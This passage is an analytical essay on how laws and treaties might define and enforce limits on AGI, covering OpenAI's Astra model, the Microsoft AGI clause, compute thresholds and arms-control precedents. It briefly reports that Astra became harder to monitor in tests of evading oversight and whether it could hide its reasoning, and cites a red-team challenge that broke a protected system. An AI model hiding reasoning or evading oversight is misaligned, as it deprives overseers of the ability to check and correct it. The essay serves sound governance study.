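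The harm tests have a different gap, because they would not cover Astra until someone produced convincing evidence that it could do enormous damage. That evidence may get harder to collect as models improve. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. Its researchers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fried reports that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so the method had not failed, but the company called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious. An examiner who relied on the same method could miss when a model first met the legal definition.

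### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes this definition beside the company's claims for Astra. Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Specialists in Australia disputed OpenAI's claim, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026).

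The main laws on frontier models now in force impose no duties that depend on whether a system counts as AGI. For several years, however, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

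The charter's definition was too loose for a dispute of that size. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had replaced it with a financial test. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a modest chatbot with a billion subscribers, or lose money on a system that outperformed every scientist.

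In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would use. The terms also limited the computing power of any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration. Like the EU and California, the two companies used compute when they needed a numerical measure.

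Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what the panel could decide. Payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft also keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. That is the most natural reading of the announcement, although the announcement does not mention the research rights that were to last until the panel confirmed AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his statement had no effect on the payments.

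Two companies that had excellent lawyers and wanted to avoid a lawsuit tried to define "AGI" using a description, a sum of money and a panel, then settled on dates instead. Dates suited them because they mainly needed to know who would pay whom and for how long. Dates would be harder to use in a safety law because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous. But the companies' experience suggests that legislators should avoid making large consequences depend on the word "AGI", even if experts decide whether it applies.

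### The argument for banning precursors

The best-known legal criticism of proposals to ban AGI is *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, which a lawyer published in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. It responds to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a rule that defines what it bans by the final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it".

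A definition that says what a model "could" do covers the model's abilities, so it can apply before anything has happened, just as a court can punish someone for possessing a bomb that has not gone off. The difficulty is proving what the model could do. A bomb disposal expert can tell the court what the bomb would have done, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI model.

To address that difficulty, the lawyer proposes that legislators ban measurable conditions that come before the harm and make developers strictly liable, so that prosecutors need not prove intent or carelessness. Other laws already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and US export law punishes the supply of restricted software without a licence regardless of the supplier's intent.

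The lawyer's main examples from arms control are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The figures are real, but only some belong to treaties and none is a ban on possession. Japan, for example, legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries. Arms control therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that inspectors need numbers even where the prohibition is broad.

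A fixed threshold suits plutonium better than computing power because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed slowly. Epoch AI's Ho estimates that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold each year. If the amount of plutonium needed had fallen that fast, 8 kilograms would have become 80 grams after two years, and the IAEA would have had to detect amounts that small.

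The lawyer would prefer thresholds based on abilities, and offers copying oneself, gathering resources and deceiving people systematically only as illustrations. The list of precursors in the Sanders-Casar bill is an attempt to set such thresholds, and it shows how hard they are to draft. To make "systematic deception" as precise as a weight limit of 8 kilograms, drafters would have to specify the test, the number of attempts and the failure rate. Without those details, a list of precursors is still vague, and it may cover more models than the original definition did.

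Another LessWrong writer, TsviBT, had asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, since the law uses them all the time. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could describe almost any contract, and people have gone to prison under it. Courts made the phrase workable over many decades by deciding which agreements it covers. The lawyer replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one about AGI. The lawyer also expects that a ban would rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and that companies would then treat it like tax law, staying just within its wording while defeating its purpose.

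Judges in AI cases will not have the century of earlier cases that antitrust judges could learn from. This point is stronger than the one about fines, because legislators can choose a different penalty. The Sanders-Casar bill, for example, provides for prison. But an unclear definition is a further problem when the penalty is prison, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A broad standard therefore works better for a regulator who can order changes to a model than for a prosecutor.

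The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and it also lists particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine is not on the lists because water companies and factories need it. In 2021, investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The broad prohibition covered this attack, but a treaty that only listed chemicals would not have covered it. An AI treaty could likewise forbid a broad class of dangerous development and use compute thresholds only to decide whom to inspect.

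Even a combined rule needs protection from companies that arrange their work to stay outside it. Barnett is concerned about distributed training, in which many small groups of chips train one model together over the internet. Take the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored site. A hundred such sites, each legal if considered alone, would together perform

100 × 16 × (4 × 10^14) = 6.4 × 10^17 operations a second

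and would reach the banned total of 10^24 in about 18 days. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen this, though researchers keep publishing ways to reduce the delay. Better wording closes the legal loophole, because the treaty can add up all the operations that go into one model wherever they take place. Finding the hundred sites is a separate problem. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, and admits that a skilled adversary might get around the internet providers.

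### Rules that were clear and states that broke them

An AI treaty with clear definitions would still depend on governments to enforce it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at how the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies handled three countries.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the end of the 1990s. After Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, the IAEA inspected the sites and found Iran in violation of its obligations. The agency could not punish Iran, so it reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and then to a deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in 2016.

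Precise limits may not be enough to make an AI treaty enforceable, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows. The deal allowed Iran to keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In July 2019 Iran exceeded both limits, and the IAEA confirmed it within days. The clear limits allowed inspectors to identify the breaches, but their report could not restore a deal that one of the main parties had abandoned.

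Inspections depend on political support, as later events in Iran showed. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them nine days after that. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, so inspectors knew less about its uranium than before.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal powers. It can send inspectors to a member state at 12 hours' notice, in a procedure called a challenge inspection, but no government had requested one by 2024. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's membership rights over the use of chemical weapons. Stricter measures needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia had a veto.

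In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of the allegations. In both this case and Syria's, the obstacle was Russia's veto on the UN Security Council, not the definition of a chemical weapon.

Wasil still thinks such agencies are worth having. Their inspectors gave governments reliable information during the Iranian crisis, and decades of fairly good compliance can be valuable even if they end. Wasil therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to give safety research more time, perhaps 10 or 30 years, rather than delay advanced AI forever. That goal is sensible if the research succeeds, but intermittent compliance is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a single violation could be fatal.

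### Leaving an agreement

Most treaties let a government leave, so it doesn't have to break one it dislikes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental agreements. Some of the agreements run for a fixed period, but none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave early.

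| Agreement | What it limits | What happened | Did unclear wording contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size of warships and their guns | Several parties broke it fully or in spirit, and Japan gave notice | Partly, since some parties kept to the words and ignored the purpose |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | North Korea withdrew in 2003, and many states do not recognise the withdrawal | Only in the exit clause |
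| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 | No |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed nuclear warheads | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired | No |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Greenhouse gases, by national targets | The United States withdrew twice, and 57 of 194 parties had filed new targets seven months after the deadline | No |

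A treaty's exit clause is often vaguer than its limits. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". When President George W. Bush announced the US withdrawal in 2001, he cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states and the changes since the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI treaty with the same clause would give each party an easy reason to leave, since a surprising new model appears abroad every few months.

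Finke nevertheless recommends such a clause for an agreement that caps training compute. Without one, a government that changed its mind might cheat, and a country outside the agreement might catch up while the cap held the members back. The recommended notice period is four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. That would give the members time to respond to a newcomer that had just started building. It gives much less protection against a member that leaves, because a government with 100,000 chips already running permitted work would not need to build anything, and could match the minimum estimate of the compute used to train Astra within a month of the notice period ending.

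Drafters also need to define when AI has become safe enough for a cap to rise, as well as when it is too dangerous to build. Finke rates several possible conditions for accuracy and for how easily everyone can verify them. A fixed date scores high for verification but low for accuracy, and companies could spend the months before it preparing to race. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition but is harder to verify.

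Finke cites an experiment in which researchers invited testers to make a protected AI system produce harmful output on ten test cases. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If regulators enforcing a treaty had accepted the first result as proof of safety, they would have relaxed its limits too soon.

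Finke proposes postponing the definition. The cap would apply at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the arrangement for two years or end it. This is more honest than adopting a formula nobody believes in, and the restrictions would give researchers time. However, a government that wanted to resume development could do so by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. Finke also mentions letting a smaller group of signatories approve the next phase, which would prevent one government from blocking it but might lead that government to withdraw.

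### Which failures better wording would cure

Better drafting would help most with failures within a single country. Legislators can exclude businesses such as banks and bakeries, count training across multiple sites together, and state whether a test applies to the model or the finished product. They can also name the body that decides and set a deadline for its decision. None of this requires agreement on what intelligence is, and courts and officials in a working legal system would mostly enforce the result.

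Clearer wording has a smaller effect between states. It makes a violation harder to deny, which helps governments that already want to act, and it could have narrowed the argument over North Korea's withdrawal. It would not have kept the United States in the Iran deal or removed Russia's veto. Those problems need other remedies, such as the import bans that Trager and colleagues propose, which do not require a Security Council vote.

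Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect drafting and willing governments. Until a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Nor does anyone know which ability would let AI improve itself without further human help. Barnett argues that governments may therefore pass a "point of no return" without noticing, and lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI, assessing how easily each could be undone.

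| How easily governments could reverse it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; nobody is ready to punish violations; AI companies gain political influence |
| Difficult | Chips spread to unknown owners; chipmaking spreads to more countries; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | Training becomes far more efficient; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

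Most of the political obstacles are in the top row. A new president can accept inspectors whom the last one refused, as American and Soviet leaders eventually did for nuclear missiles. But leaders who act only after a dangerous model has leaked will be too late, because the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and people can copy them anywhere.

Barnett therefore recommends measures that don't depend on knowing where the danger begins. Governments would find out who owns AI chips, require new chips to report their location in order to work, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. They would also discourage chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett considers the costs relatively small. They would look larger to a university or a small country that had to rent from a foreign cloud company. The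 few firms that own the data centres would gain customers and influence.

A disputed definition still affects how far the plan would have to go. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. But the paper also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and OpenAI has already given other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If an inspectorate decided that those models or Astra itself met the definition, it would have to control their use as well as limit training, and monitor groups of only a few chips.
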